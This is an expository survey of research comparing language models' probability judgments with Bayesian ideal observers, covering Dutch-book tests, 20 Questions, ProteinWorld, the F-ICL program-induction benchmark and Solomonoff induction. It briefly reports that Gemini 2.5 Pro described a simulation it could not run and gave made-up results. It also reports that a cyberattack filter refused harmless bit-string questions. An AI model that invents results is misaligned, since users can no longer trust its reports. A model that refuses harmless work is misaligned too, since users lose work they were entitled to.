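Before comparing a model's numbers with a posterior, a researcher should check that they follow the rules of probability. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) tested this in *From Prompts to Posteriors* with *Dutch books*, sets of bets that are each fair by the model's own probabilities but together lose money whatever happens. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 50 percent chance that a Democrat wins the 2028 US presidential election and, in a separate conversation, a 55 percent chance that a candidate who is not a Democrat wins. Someone who bought both bets at those prices would pay $1.05 for a certain return of $1.

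They tested three rules on ten scenarios each: an event and its opposite must add up to 100 percent, a narrower event can't be more probable than a broader one that includes it, and two descriptions of the same event must get the same probability. When each question came in a separate conversation, the models broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. Gemini, for example, broke the second rule by giving Russia a 60 percent chance of controlling at least 70 percent of the Donbas but an 80 percent chance of controlling at least 75 percent.

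When the questions came in the same conversation, violations fell to 10 percent for Gemini and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model. Filbry and colleagues conclude that the models can apply the rules but have no persistent set of beliefs to draw on when answering separate questions.

The test across conversations is strict because it counts any difference as a violation, however small. The models' answers contained some randomness, so even two identical questions could have failed it. One pair of supposedly equivalent questions asks whether courts will "block" or "strike down" a set of restrictions, but a court can block a rule temporarily without striking it down. The test within a conversation is easier to pass, since a model only has to subtract its earlier answer of 50 percent from 100. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) adds that a decision maker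 can truthfully report beliefs that don't fully obey the rules of probability. For comparisons with an ideal observer, it is better to ask for the probabilities of all the tasks in one prompt.

### A reference from the model's own judgments

Filbry and colleagues next tested how models update their beliefs in the guessing game 20 Questions, with 40 target animals. No existing table gives the probability of every answer for every animal, so they built the reference from the model's own judgments. They asked the model about each pair of animal and question separately, multiplied the resulting likelihoods for each animal, and compared the product with the model's judgment of how well that animal fits all the answers together.

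For instance, a model might give the first two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.9 if the animal is a yak, and 0.9 and 0.5 if it is a zebra. The products are 0.81 and 0.45, so with equal priors the reference gives the yak 64 percent. If the model rates both animals as equally compatible with the two answers together, it gives the yak 50 percent, which is inconsistent with the probabilities it gave for the separate answers.

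This measures how consistently a model applies its beliefs, whether or not they are true. A model that believed yaks lay eggs could score perfectly as long as it applied that belief everywhere. The model also proposes the animals itself, so any it leaves out are missing from the reference too, the drawback noted earlier.

### Passive and active oracles

In 20 Questions and in many conversations with users, a model's beliefs affect what it asks next and therefore what evidence it gets. Filbry and colleagues therefore use two oracles, neither of which knows the right answer in advance. The *passive oracle* receives the model's questions and the answers to them, and calculates what the model should have believed. The *active oracle* plays its own game and picks each question to reduce its uncertainty as much as possible on average, so it may end up with different evidence.

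The passive oracle isolates errors in updating. A model that asked useless questions but drew the right conclusions from the answers would match it exactly. The active oracle shows the total effect of the model's errors, because a wrong belief also leads to worse questions. Filbry and colleagues score the first comparison by the divergence KL(oracle ‖ model), with a floor of one in a million, and the second by the difference in the probability given to the true answer. The scores are in different units, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much of the loss comes from poor questions.

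Without reasoning, all five open models tested diverged strongly from the passive oracle after only a few questions. By the end, they assigned the true answer a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than the active oracle did. Some of the weaker models ended 20 Questions with accuracy close to zero.

Reasoning greatly improved all three models that support it. Gemma 4 31B stayed mostly consistent for up to ten questions. But part of the improvement may come from the read-out method, because Filbry and colleagues used token probabilities for models without reasoning and stated probabilities for models with it.

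They also compared the reasoning models with BED-LLM, a recent system that uses a model only to get individual likelihoods and does the rest of the calculation outside it. When the reasoning models carried out the whole procedure themselves, they identified the animals about as often as BED-LLM did.

### Invented proteins

Their other test, ProteinWorld, has no such problem with the read-out because the model always states its probability for each protein in a fictional set. It also removes any doubt about the right prior and likelihood, because each prompt gives the prior and the distribution of each protein's properties, along with the available experiments and the results so far.

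In the simple version, each experiment reveals one property exactly, and a formula gives the posterior directly. One small example has four equally likely proteins and a single measurement of −1.47. The probability density of that value is 0.354 for Xylocorein, 0.012 for Nebulase, and almost zero for the other two. The posterior probability of Xylocorein is therefore 0.354 / (0.354 + 0.012), or about 97 percent. Without reasoning, Gemma 4 31B correctly ranked Xylocorein first but gave it 64 percent and Nebulase 36 percent, a divergence of 0.46 bits. With reasoning, it gave exactly the right probabilities.

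Across all 40 runs, with eight proteins and up to six experiments, the reasoning models' divergence stayed close to zero, and Gemma 4 31B matched the active oracle throughout. The remaining errors occurred when a model made an arithmetic mistake or reached its token limit before finishing. The models also often spent thousands of tokens rechecking a correct result.

In the hard version, properties depend on each other in complicated ways and no formula gives the posterior. The oracle approximates it by *Monte Carlo simulation*, which draws many random proteins and checks how often each kind would produce the observed results. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognized that it needed such a simulation but could not run code. In the example below, it described a simulation anyway and reported made-up results. When the researchers told it not to simulate, it reasoned from the average properties and wrongly ruled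 out two proteins. It wrote a correct simulation when they let it run code.

| Protein | Oracle | Reasoning only | Reasoning, told not to simulate | Reasoning and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronocortin | 0.360 | 0.102 | 0.546 | 0.372 |
| Glycorectin | 0.216 | 0.008 | 0.454 | 0.214 |
| Luminase | 0.162 | 0.043 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Somatoplexin | 0.261 | 0.847 | 0 | 0.266 |
| Total variation distance | | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.02 |
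| KL(oracle ‖ model), in bits | | 1.5 | 7.1 | 0.001 |

The two measures rank the failures differently. The made-up simulation is further from the oracle by total variation distance, but ruling out two proteins with a combined probability of 42 percent is far worse by the divergence. No later experiment could have corrected that error. The exact value of 7.1 depends on the floor of one in a million.

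Over all the runs of the hard version, code brought both the divergence and the distance from the active oracle close to zero. Filbry and colleagues tested only Gemini 2.5 Pro with code. One of their other models did not invent simulation results, so not all reasoning models fail in that way. Gemini's success with code is strong evidence that a model can do the calculation when the prompt specifies everything in it. But a user who gives three labelled sentences doesn't specify the possible tasks or how common they are, and running code doesn't supply that information.

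### Accuracy and the use of cues

Researchers can also learn about a model's beliefs from its plain answers if they collect many and vary the evidence systematically, as perception researchers do with people. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) applied this approach to nine models. Its benchmark, BayesBench, is unrelated to the one of the same name by Samanta and colleagues. The models estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio of two lines' lengths, the straight-line distance between the ends of a maze path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript.

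The models, which include GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-5 Mini, are now old. OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, according to its *Changelog*, and the GPT-6.1 Sol that Jhang tested is newer still. We can infer little about current models from these scores, but the benchmark shows how a model can be accurate and still use its evidence poorly.

In the first three tasks, a model could get the information as text, as an image or as both. If the errors of the two cues are independent and average to zero, the best weighted average gives each cue a weight in proportion to one over the variance of its error:

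weight of text = (1/σ²_text) / (1/σ²_text + 1/σ²_image)

On the maze task, GPT-5 Mini's typical error was 0.01 from text and 0.2 from images, relative to the error from always guessing the middle of the range. An error 20 times as large means a variance 400 times as large, so the image should get a weight of 1/401, or about 0.25%. But when the model had both cues, the image still influenced its answers. GPT-5 Mini was among the most accurate models overall but combined cues poorly. Its near-perfect text score probably comes from some remaining reasoning, which Ma and colleagues could reduce but not switch off.

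Ma and colleagues score the use of cues by dividing the reference's error by the model's error, so a value below 1 means the model wasted information. This ratio resembles Tanner and Birdsall's efficiency, but is not squared. Llama 4 Maverick scored above 1, which would be impossible if the reference were a true ideal observer. The reference is only the best *linear* combination of the answers the model gave to each cue alone. A model that sees both cues at once can combine them in other ways, and a more flexible statistical model predicted Maverick's answers better. They call one version of this reference an "oracle" because they calibrate it with the true values, which is a third use of the word.

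A third score measures changes in how the model weighs evidence against expectation. When a line is hard to see, a Bayesian observer moves its estimate towards the average of the lines it has seen before. If that average is 0.5 and the current line looks like 0.7, an observer that gives the average a quarter of the weight estimates 0.65. Ma and colleagues blurred the images, provided a longer history or told the model that the data were noisy, and checked whether the model put more weight on the average, as it should.

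GPT-5 Mini had the highest total on this score, despite its poor use of cues. The score counts only the direction of each change, so a tiny adjustment gets the same credit as one of the right size, and a model whose weight doesn't change also gets the point. The score can show that a model responds to uncertainty in roughly the right way, but measuring an oracle gap also requires knowing how large the response should have been.

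## A worked benchmark: exact inference over short programs

In August 2026, Ozelim and Zenil published F-ICL, a benchmark that specifies how far a model's probabilities should move after each example. A hidden program for a tiny computer turns strings of 0s and 1s into other strings, and the model has to predict the program's output. The computer is so simple that a researcher can run every program up to a given length and, using a prior that favours short programs, calculate the ideal observer's probabilities exactly.

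### A computer with five instructions

The computer, called F, has a tape of 128 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, and a head that points to one cell at a time. At the start, the input sits in the middle of the tape with the head on its first bit, and all other cells hold 0. A program is a string of these instructions:

| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| `<` | Move the head one cell left |
| `>` | Move the head one cell right |
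| `+` | Flip the bit under the head |
| `[` | If the bit is 0, jump past the matching `]` |
| `]` | If the bit is 1, jump back to just after the matching `[` |

The brackets make a loop that repeats while the head is on a 1. The output is the stretch of tape the head visited. For example, `>+<` turns the input 10 into 11, because the head moves right, flips the 0 and moves back.

Of the roughly 1.5 billion strings of up to 13 instructions, 86 million have matching brackets, which is F's only requirement for a valid program. Ozelim and Zenil ran these programs on every input of up to eight bits and stopped each run after 1,024 steps, since some programs loop forever.

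The prior gives each program a weight that depends on its length. A program of L instructions takes (L + 1) × log₂ 6 bits to write down, because each position can hold one of the five instructions or a mark for the end. Each bit halves the weight:

weight = 2^(−ℓ), where ℓ = (L + 1) × log₂ 6, rounded up

A program with one instruction therefore takes 6 bits and has a weight of 1/64. A program with three instructions takes 11 bits and has a weight of 1/2048. In some of the tasks, the weight also falls as the program's running time increases.

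The programs make no mistakes, so the likelihood of the examples is 1 if a program reproduces all of them and 0 if it doesn't. The posterior predictive is then a ratio of two sums:

P(output | new input, examples) = (weight of all programs that fit the examples and give this output) / (weight of all programs that fit the examples)

### A case with three programs

Suppose the only example is that the input 1 gives the output 0, and the new input is 00. Four programs of up to three instructions fit the example. One of them, `+[]`, never halts on the new input, and F-ICL counts only programs that do. That leaves three:

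| Program | Effect on the first bit | Weight | Output for 00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `+` | Flips it | 32/2048 | 1 |
| `+++` | Flips it three times | 1/2048 | 1 |
| `[+]` | Sets it to 0 | 1/2048 | 0 |

The first two programs always give the same output, so we add their weights. Output 1 has 33 of the 34 parts of the total weight, or 97 percent. Suppose a second example shows that input 0 gives output 0. Only `[+]` fits both examples, so the answer changes to 0 with certainty.

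If the hidden program was `[+]`, the ideal observer was confidently wrong after one example and needed two to identify it. F-ICL uses this number of examples as a measure of the task's difficulty. Allowing longer programs would change the percentages somewhat, but the calculation would be the same.

### Tasks and their flipped twins

Because the tape starts full of 0s, short programs produce more 0s than 1s. Setting a bit to 0 takes three instructions, `[+]`, while setting it to 1 takes four, `[+]+`, so the second program has a quarter of the first's weight. Under this prior, an output would start with a 1 only 28 percent of the time.

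Ozelim and Zenil removed this bias by adding one bit to the front of every program. The bit determines whether the program runs as usual or runs on flipped input and has its output flipped back. They also gave every task a twin with the 0s and 1s swapped. The ideal observer assigns each output in one task the same probability as the flipped output in its twin, so any other difference between a model's responses to the two tasks comes from the model.

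The benchmark has 120 *induction* tasks and 300 *continuation* tasks, including the twins. In induction, a model sees up to eight examples of a program's inputs and outputs and predicts the output for a new input. In continuation, it sees one input and the output so far, and predicts whether 0, 1 or the end comes next.

For the induction tasks the models received, the ideal observer considers programs of up to six instructions. When the researchers rescored the same answers with programs of up to 13 instructions, the ranking of the runs barely changed (rank correlation of 0.975).

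### A score with a fixed middle

The score is based on D, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the model's probabilities and the ideal observer's, averaged over all predictions of one kind. It compares D with the same average for two other predictors. D_random is the average for a predictor that gives 0, 1 and "end" equal probability, and D_worst is the average for one that always puts all its probability on the least likely option.

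score = ½ + ½ × (D_random − D) / D_random, if D is at most D_random

score = ½ × (D_worst − D) / (D_worst − D_random), if D is larger

The ideal observer thus scores 1, random keystrokes score 0.5, and the worst predictor scores 0. The final score is the average of the induction and continuation scores.

In the three-program case, the ideal observer gives the output 1 a probability of 97 percent after the first example. If 0 and 1 are the only candidates, random keystrokes give each 50 percent, which is 0.24 bits from the ideal observer, and the worst predictor is 0.90 bits away. A model that gives the output 1 a probability of 80 percent is 0.06 bits away and scores 0.88, while one that gives it 30 percent is 0.41 bits away and scores 0.37.

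Random typing predicts better than one might expect because long strings need more keystrokes than short ones, so it favours short outputs, as the ideal observer does. Ozelim and Zenil point out that random typing is equivalent to a prior over programs that can only print and have no loops. A model that scores below 0.5 may therefore still have inferred something.

### Right answers, distant probabilities

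Ozelim and Zenil tested 105 configurations, counting the same model separately when it ran at a different numerical precision or through a different service. The best configurations answered 92 percent of the induction tasks correctly after eight examples. But 45 of the 46 models with usable probabilities scored below 0.5.

| Predictor | Score | Correct after eight examples |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal observer | 1 | 100% |
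| Average of the ideal observer's predictions at each stage, whatever the task | 0.73 | |
| One fixed table of average output frequencies | 0.60 | |
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, open weights) | 0.51 | 32% |
| Random keystrokes | 0.50 | |
| GPT-4o, version of May 2024 | 0.43 | 92% |
| Counts of the bits seen so far | 0.41 | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.33 | 86% |

The only model to reach the middle point was gpt-oss-20b, which got about a third of the answers right. GPT-4o scored lower despite getting nearly all of them right. Across the models, accuracy and score were essentially unrelated. The two averages near the top of the table involve no inference about the task, but the researchers computed them from the ideal observer's predictions, so nobody could build either one without already having those predictions.

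The models also learned slowly. The ideal observer's best guess is right 98 percent of the time after four examples and always right after five, while the models averaged 62 percent accuracy after eight. On the tasks it solved, the typical model needed about two and a half times as many examples as the ideal observer.

In 69 of the 81 runs with usable probabilities, the model was farther from the ideal observer after one example than after none. Ozelim and Zenil conclude that models commit too strongly to a single example. At least part of the increase in distance may have a simpler explanation. The ideal observer becomes much more certain after one example, so a model that hardly reacted would also end up farther from it. Among outputs that still fitted the evidence, the models were less certain than the ideal observer, with an average uncertainty of 1.46 bits after one example against 0.93.

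### Copied outputs and lost answers

In 41 percent of errors, the model copied the output of one of the examples, and this share had risen to 70 percent by the eighth example. In the case with three programs, a model that copied would answer 0 after the first example, where the evidence favours 1. In 46 percent of errors, the answer had the wrong length.

Only 2.8 percent of errors matched the ideal observer's best guess at that point, so too strong a preference for simple programs does not explain the models' failures. Where several outputs were still possible, 31 percent of errors were outputs that no reference program that fit the examples could have produced. These errors don't necessarily show bad reasoning, because a longer or slower program outside the reference might fit the examples and produce them.

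Models also abandoned correct answers when they saw more examples, which an ideal observer can do too. Suppose the true program has a prior probability of 20 percent, a second program has 50 percent and a third has 30 percent. The true program and the second give the same answer for the new input, and the third gives a different one, so the correct answer starts with a probability of 70 percent. If the next example rules out only the second program, the true program rises to 40 percent and the third to 60, and the best guess is wrong until another example rules out the third.

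On F-ICL's tasks, however, the ideal observer lost only one correct answer for every nine it gained. These losses all happened within the first two examples, and it later recovered every lost answer. The models lost one correct answer for every two they gained. In 24 percent of the cases where a model had a task right at some point, it had it wrong at the end.

The twins provide a test that works under any prior that treats 0 and 1 alike. A model that had worked out the rule would give the flipped answer to the flipped task, but the median model did so 52 percent of the time. Together with the copying, this is good evidence that many models were partly matching patterns in the strings.

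### Size and instruction tuning

Larger models answered more accurately but did not come measurably closer to the ideal observer. Across 32 models with 0.8 to 675 billion parameters, the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.39. The correlation between size and the score was 0.10, and its uncertainty range (−0.26 to 0.43) includes values that would indicate a moderate effect. Within Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family, going from 0.8 to 27 billion parameters raised accuracy by 30 percentage points and the score by 0.04.

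In two model families, the researchers compared a base model, trained only to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions and to reason. The score fell after instruction tuning in both families.

| Family | Base | Instruction-tuned | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.45 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

The number of lost answers also rose, from 9 in the Ministral base model to 39 and then 54, and from 35 in the Qwen base model to 60 and then 69. OpenAI's later models scored between 0.27 and 0.37, also lower than the GPT-4o of May 2024. But providers expose token probabilities only when reasoning is off or minimal, so these scores don't describe the models as people normally use them. The older and newer models also ran through different services, which can change the results.

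### What the models were never told

A model learns from the prompt only that one fixed program produced the outputs. Ozelim and Zenil did not tell the models about the machine, its five instructions, the prior or the limit of 13 instructions. A model that reasoned perfectly from a different idea of what programs people usually write would still score below 1. The researchers therefore describe the score as closeness to one particular reference and explicitly reject the reading that a rational model should have given the same probabilities.

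The obvious next experiment, which they plan to run, is to put the machine and the prior in the prompt. This could change the result a great deal, since reasoning models performed almost exact inference in the simple version of ProteinWorld, where the prompt disclosed everything.

The choice of machine also matters more for short programs than for long ones. One computer can imitate another by running a translation program, which adds proportionally little to a long description. But no program in F-ICL is longer than 37 bits, and the translation program could be just as long. Ozelim and Zenil found that short strings rank similarly in simplicity on two quite different machines, with a correlation of about 0.91. They have not computed the ideal observer's predictions on a second machine, although they derive a bound on total loss that also holds for rival priors.

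### Selected tasks

The researchers chose equal numbers of continuation tasks for each output length from three to eight bits, and for low, medium and high complexity, because drawing tasks at random from their prior would have produced mostly very short outputs. The ideal observer's calculation ignores this selection, so it is ideal for tasks drawn from the prior but not for the tasks in the benchmark.

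On the symbols that actually came next in the continuation tasks, the reference had an average log loss of 2.65 bits, considerably worse than the log₂ 3 (about 1.58) bits that random keystrokes always lose. Of the 80 runs with complete scores, 39 predicted these symbols better than the reference did.

Much of this comes from predicting where the output ends. After two bits, the reference gives an average probability of 82 percent that the output is over, but the selection contains no output that short. That leaves 18 percent for 0 and 1 together, so such a prediction loses at least 2.5 bits. A model that correctly expected the output to continue would have lost points for departing from the reference.

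On the induction tasks, the reference and random keystrokes predicted the actual outputs equally well, each with an average loss of 0.93 bits. The researchers also selected these tasks, keeping only those on which the ideal observer reaches the right answer by the last example. An observer who knew this would have a reason to favour some programs over others.

### Scoring the bits alone

Predictions about where the output ends account for 89 percent of the divergence in the continuation tasks, and both the reference and the models make them poorly. When the reference assigned a probability of at least 50 percent to the output being over, it was over only 20 percent of the time, which is much closer to the models' average of 24 percent. When the reference assigned less than 10 percent, the output ended 0.7 percent of the time, but the models assigned 43 percent.

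One of the models' mistakes doesn't depend on the choice of reference. The output can't end before its first bit, yet the median model assigned a 44 percent probability to its ending there. Chat training, which teaches a model when to stop writing, may be the cause, but Ozelim and Zenil did not test this.

They rescored the continuation tasks without the end symbol, comparing only the relative probabilities of 0 and 1. The main finding still held, but the effect was roughly a third of its original size. On the bits alone, 69 of 80 runs were farther from the reference than random keystrokes, compared with 77 of 80 on the full score. The average distance was 0.121 bits for the models and 0.057 for random keystrokes. A distance of 0.057 bits is about the gap between a 50/50 prediction and a 77/23 one, so the reference's prediction for the next bit was often far from certain.

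The ranking of the runs on the full measure does not hold when only the bits are scored. It has a rank correlation of 0.97 with the ranking on the end symbol but only 0.18 with the ranking on the bits. Ozelim and Zenil therefore label the results on size, instruction tuning and successive OpenAI models as findings about where models expect an output to end. This makes the lower scores after instruction tuning weak evidence that it harms inference. The rise in lost answers is better evidence, because it comes from the answers themselves.

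The gap in induction, which has no end symbol to predict separately, also narrows with more evidence. The average induction score is 0.41 over all stages and 0.49 over predictions made after seven or eight examples. The number of runs above the middle point rises from 1 to 25 of 81, and most of the models that cross it are from the newest families. The later figures rest on few predictions, however, because by the eighth example only one output is still possible in 93 percent of the tasks, and every predictor has a distance of zero on those tasks.

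### When a broken read-out scores well

A model can improve its score by failing to follow the format. Ozelim and Zenil gave five models the same tasks in differently formatted prompts. Switching to a plain chat format raised four models' scores by up to 0.26, while their accuracy fell from 26–46 percent to 0–11 percent. Several of these models ended up 0.189 bits from the reference, the same distance as a predictor that gives 0, 1 and the end symbol equal probabilities. The scoring software also records equal probabilities when it can't find any of the three symbols among the model's likely tokens. With the format intact, the models were between 0.333 and 0.668 bits from the reference, so falling back to equal probabilities brought them closer to it.

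Small formatting choices can affect the distance. The prompt uses a full stop to mark the end of the output, and replacing it with an x cut the distance for Qwen3.5-4B from 0.469 to 0.229 bits. Rewording the instructions or shuffling the examples made little difference.

The researchers therefore checked the read-outs for signs of failure. Equal probabilities led them to a formatting fault in their first run of Google's Gemma 4 models. After they fixed it, these models were among the farthest from the reference. They also looked for two symbols with exactly the same probability, which happens when a service returns only the most likely tokens and the software fills in the same tiny value for the missing ones. This check led them to two base models, of different sizes and designs, with identical scores. The researchers ran 19 configurations again with longer lists of tokens, and the two models'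 scores then differed. They could not do this for commercial services, which limit the length of the list.

Six models returned empty replies to more than half of the questions because of faults in how they were served, so the researchers left out their accuracy figures. A filter against cyberattacks refused 16 percent of the induction questions given to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, although they contained only short strings of bits. With refusals counted as errors, the model got 89 percent right after eight examples. It got 99 percent right on the questions it answered, so the panel's maximum of 92 percent understates what the best models could do.

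### Solomonoff induction

F-ICL is a finite version of a much older ideal. In the 1960s, Ray Solomonoff proposed predicting a sequence by considering every program that could have produced it, with more weight for shorter programs. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (2025) gives the definition for a sequence x and a next bit b:

M(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x

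P(b comes next | x) = M(x followed by b) / M(x)

Nobody can compute this sum exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to determine what each will eventually output, but the paper argues that training a language model to predict text approximates it. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) takes a more direct approach, training networks on the outputs of randomly drawn programs for a machine similar to F. Random draws supply unlimited training data, but the researchers could compare the networks only with a loose bound on the ideal loss. F-ICL's enumeration gives the exact posterior, though only for a small set of programs.

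Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026) make the strongest claim against the idea in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*. They gave 26 open models sequences of the digits 0, 1 and 2 and compared each model with a formula that counts how often each digit has appeared. If a Bayesian mixture gives this formula a tenth of its prior weight, the mixture's total log loss can never exceed the formula's by more than log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits. After 24 digits, every model exceeded that limit on its worst sequence. The gap was 4.5 bits for the best model and 36.5 for the median one.

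The title is broader than this result supports. The limit of 3.32 bits comes from giving the formula a weight of one tenth, and a mixture that gave it less could fall further behind. Over 256 digits, three models' deficits levelled off at roughly 7 to 13 bits, as such a mixture's would, while three others' kept growing.

Zenil and colleagues also tested the two families in which instruction tuning had lowered the F-ICL score. A score of 0 on this test means that a model's losses vary with program length as the Bayesian mixture's do, and 1 means that they don't vary with it. The three Ministral versions scored 0.06, 0.07 and 0.11, and the three Qwen versions scored 0.14, 0.20 and 0.20, so further training had hardly changed the results. The test counts only the three digit tokens, so predictions about where the output ends don't affect it. The contrast with the F-ICL results fits the suspicion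 that instruction tuning mainly changed when models expect an output to stop. However, the tasks differ, and this measure is also sensitive to format. Adding a space after each digit changed one Gemma model's score from 2.47 to −1.74.

A low training loss can hide weaker inference on rare prompts, as the earlier comparison of a transformer with an LSTM suggested. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) proves guarantees for predictors that only approximate the ideal one, and these are much weaker in the worst case than on average. F-ICL's prompts are probably rare, since few documents consist of the output of five-instruction programs.

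## Why a gap alone does not identify an inductive bias

The oracle gap alone does not identify a model's inductive bias, which is its tendency to prefer some generalizations over others that fit the evidence equally well. The Bayesian oracle draws the best possible inference from the same examples the model saw. Inferring the bias from the gap assumes that any difference between their probabilities must come from the model's own preferences among the tasks that fit those examples.

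Both premises need qualification. The oracle is best only for the prior, likelihood and loss (the penalty for each kind of error) that the researcher chose. The model's probabilities come from a read-out, which may not accurately reflect what the model computed. Even if both premises hold, the conclusion follows only if the prior is the sole difference between the model and the oracle.

### One answer, several causes

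A gap reported as a single number doesn't show the direction of the error. If the ideal observer gives a label a probability of 90 percent, a model that gives it 99 percent is overconfident and one that gives it 67 percent is too cautious, but both have a gap of about 0.21 bits, measured by KL(ideal ‖ model).

Seeing the probabilities themselves helps, but not enough. In the museum example with three labelled sentences, the ideal observer gives X a probability of about 21 percent for the new sentence. Suppose a model gives 30 percent. X is the label that a user who sorts by subject would want, so a researcher might conclude that the model has a bias towards subject tasks. But any one of these changes to the ideal observer would also produce 30 percent:

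| What changes | Ideal observer | Value that gives 30 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users who sort by subject (prior) | 60% | 75% |
| Share of sentences that users mislabel (likelihood) | 10% | 15% |
| Weight given to each example | 1 | 0.68 |
| Share of the model's answers that are coin flips (noise) | 0% | 30% |

Only the change in the prior amounts to a preference for one task over the other. Smaller changes in several rows at once would also produce the gap.

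A learner that picks the more likely task instead of averaging would give X only 10 percent, but so would one that averages correctly and is certain from the start that users sort by place.

If the researcher sees only the label, a difference in loss could also explain the gap. A model that answers X may have a prior above 90 percent that users sort by subject. Or it may assign X the same 21 percent probability as the ideal observer, but weight a missed X four times as heavily as a false X.

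The read-out can have a larger effect than any of these, since Kim and Kang got very different token probabilities for the same answers when the preceding text differed.

Ozelim and Zenil accept that the gap in F-ICL does not by itself identify an inductive bias, because it combines a model's own expectations about programs with any errors the model makes when it updates.

### Two learners with the same predictions

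Sometimes no amount of data can separate two causes. Suppose a learner starts out considering every coin bias equally likely, but gives each toss only half its proper weight. After h heads in n tosses, it predicts heads with probability

(1 + 0.5h) / (2 + 0.5n)

The 1 and the 2 come from the flat prior, which has the same effect as having already seen one head and one tail. Multiplying the top and bottom by two gives

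(2 + h) / (4 + n)

A second learner makes exactly the same prediction if it gives every toss full weight but starts with a Beta(2,2) prior. That prior favours coins close to fair, and has the same effect as having already seen two heads and two tails.

| Tosses seen | Flat prior, full weight (ideal) | Flat prior, half weight | Beta(2,2) prior, full weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
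| 3 heads, 1 tail | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 0.750 | 0.714 | 0.714 |
| 80 heads, 20 tails | 0.794 | 0.788 | 0.788 |

The last two columns agree for every possible series of tosses, so no number of next-toss predictions can distinguish these two learners. In general, a learner that starts with a Beta(a, b) prior and gives each toss weight w predicts the same as a full-weight learner with a Beta(a/w, b/w) prior. For example, a learner that has a flat prior and gives each toss a tenth of its weight predicts the same as a full-weight learner with a Beta(10, 10) prior. The predictions reveal how strong the prior is relative to the evidence, but not either strength separately.

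If "inductive bias" means only the pattern of predictions, the two learners have the same bias, since both lean towards fair coins to the same degree, and the gap does reveal it. But the bias is then just another description of the gap, and it doesn't predict what happens when something changes. Telling the second learner that most coins are far from fair could remove its error completely, while the first would still give each toss too little weight. Experiments that change the prior can therefore distinguish the two learners.

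### Rules that are best for some prior

The difficulty is general because of a theorem that the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s. A decision rule specifies an answer for every possible body of evidence, and it is *admissible* if no other rule does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Wald's theorem implies that when there are finitely many states, bodies of evidence and answers, every admissible rule is best for some prior.

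Suppose a user sorts sentences either by subject or by place, and mislabels one sentence in ten. A learner sees the user's label for "The bear is in the museum" and has to name the task.

| Rule | Errors if the user sorts by subject | Errors if the user sorts by place | Best if this share of users sorts by subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "subject" | 0% | 100% | 90% or more |
| Always say "place" | 100% | 0% | 10% or less |
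| Name the task that fits the label | 10% | 10% | 10% to 90% |
| Flip a coin | 50% | 50% | Never |
| Name the task that doesn't fit | 90% | 90% | Never |

An ideal observer who knew that 95 percent of users sort by subject would always answer "subject", so a learner that ignores the evidence and does the same is not necessarily failing at inference. By contrast, no prior can justify flipping a coin, because naming the task that fits the label does better for both kinds of user.

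When there are infinitely many states, some admissible rules are only limits of rules that are best for a prior. One example is the ordinary least-squares slope, Σxy / Σx². The ridge estimate approaches this slope as the prior over slopes gets broader, but no proper prior makes the least-squares slope the ideal estimate. Wald's theorem covers such limits under broader conditions.

Ozelim and Zenil cite a related result by Leike and Hutter for sequence prediction. For any predictor that a computer can run, some prior over all programs makes that predictor optimal.

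These theorems mean that a departure from one oracle is usually compatible with perfect inference from a different prior. They don't make every behaviour rational, as the coin flip shows. They establish only that a suitable prior exists, and the learner need not contain anything that resembles it. To show that a model reasons badly whatever its prior, a researcher would have to find a rule that beats it in every state. That requires knowing the likelihood and the loss, because changing either can change which rules are admissible.

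### The dispute over optimality in psychology

Psychologists argued over the same problem when Bayesian models of the mind became popular. In *Bayesian Fundamentalism or Enlightenment?* (2011), Jones and Love compared the approach with behaviourism, which also set aside mental mechanisms. According to *The Bayesian boom*, one of their main complaints was that most of these models had too few constraints, because researchers seldom measured the environment that was supposed to supply the prior and seldom used data on mental processes.

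A year later, Bowers and Davis argued in *Bayesian Just-So Stories in Psychology and Neuroscience* that researchers can adjust priors, likelihoods and losses until almost any behaviour looks optimal. They pointed to models whose builders had chosen the assumptions after seeing the data. One model explained some motion illusions as the best interpretation of an ambiguous image. To match human perception better, its builders added a function that converts an image's real contrast into the contrast people perceive.

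Griffiths, Chater and colleagues (2012), in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)*, replied that showing people to be optimal is rarely the aim. Behaviour can be optimal only for a specified problem, so a Bayesian model is a hypothesis about which problem people are solving. An experiment can refute that hypothesis but not the whole framework, just as no single experiment could refute the germ theory of disease. Griffiths and colleagues added that other kinds of model have just as many adjustable parts, and Bayesian modellers at least have to declare theirs. They agreed that a claim of optimality needs strong constraints. In a study of everyday predictions, Griffiths and Tenenbaum had therefore estimated the real distributions first and derived the model's predictions from them.

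Bowers and Davis (2012) said in their rejoinder, *Is That What Bayesians Believe?*, that even a successful model is weak evidence for its prior and likelihood, because another pair would probably fit the data as well. They discussed *probability matching*, in which people predict each of two outcomes about as often as it occurs. If one outcome occurs 70 percent of the time, matching is right 58 percent of the time, while always predicting the more likely outcome is right 70 percent of the time. Other researchers had argued that matching is close to optimal for people who expect a pattern in the outcomes. Bowers and Davis replied that a simple learning network that is not optimal produces the same behaviour.

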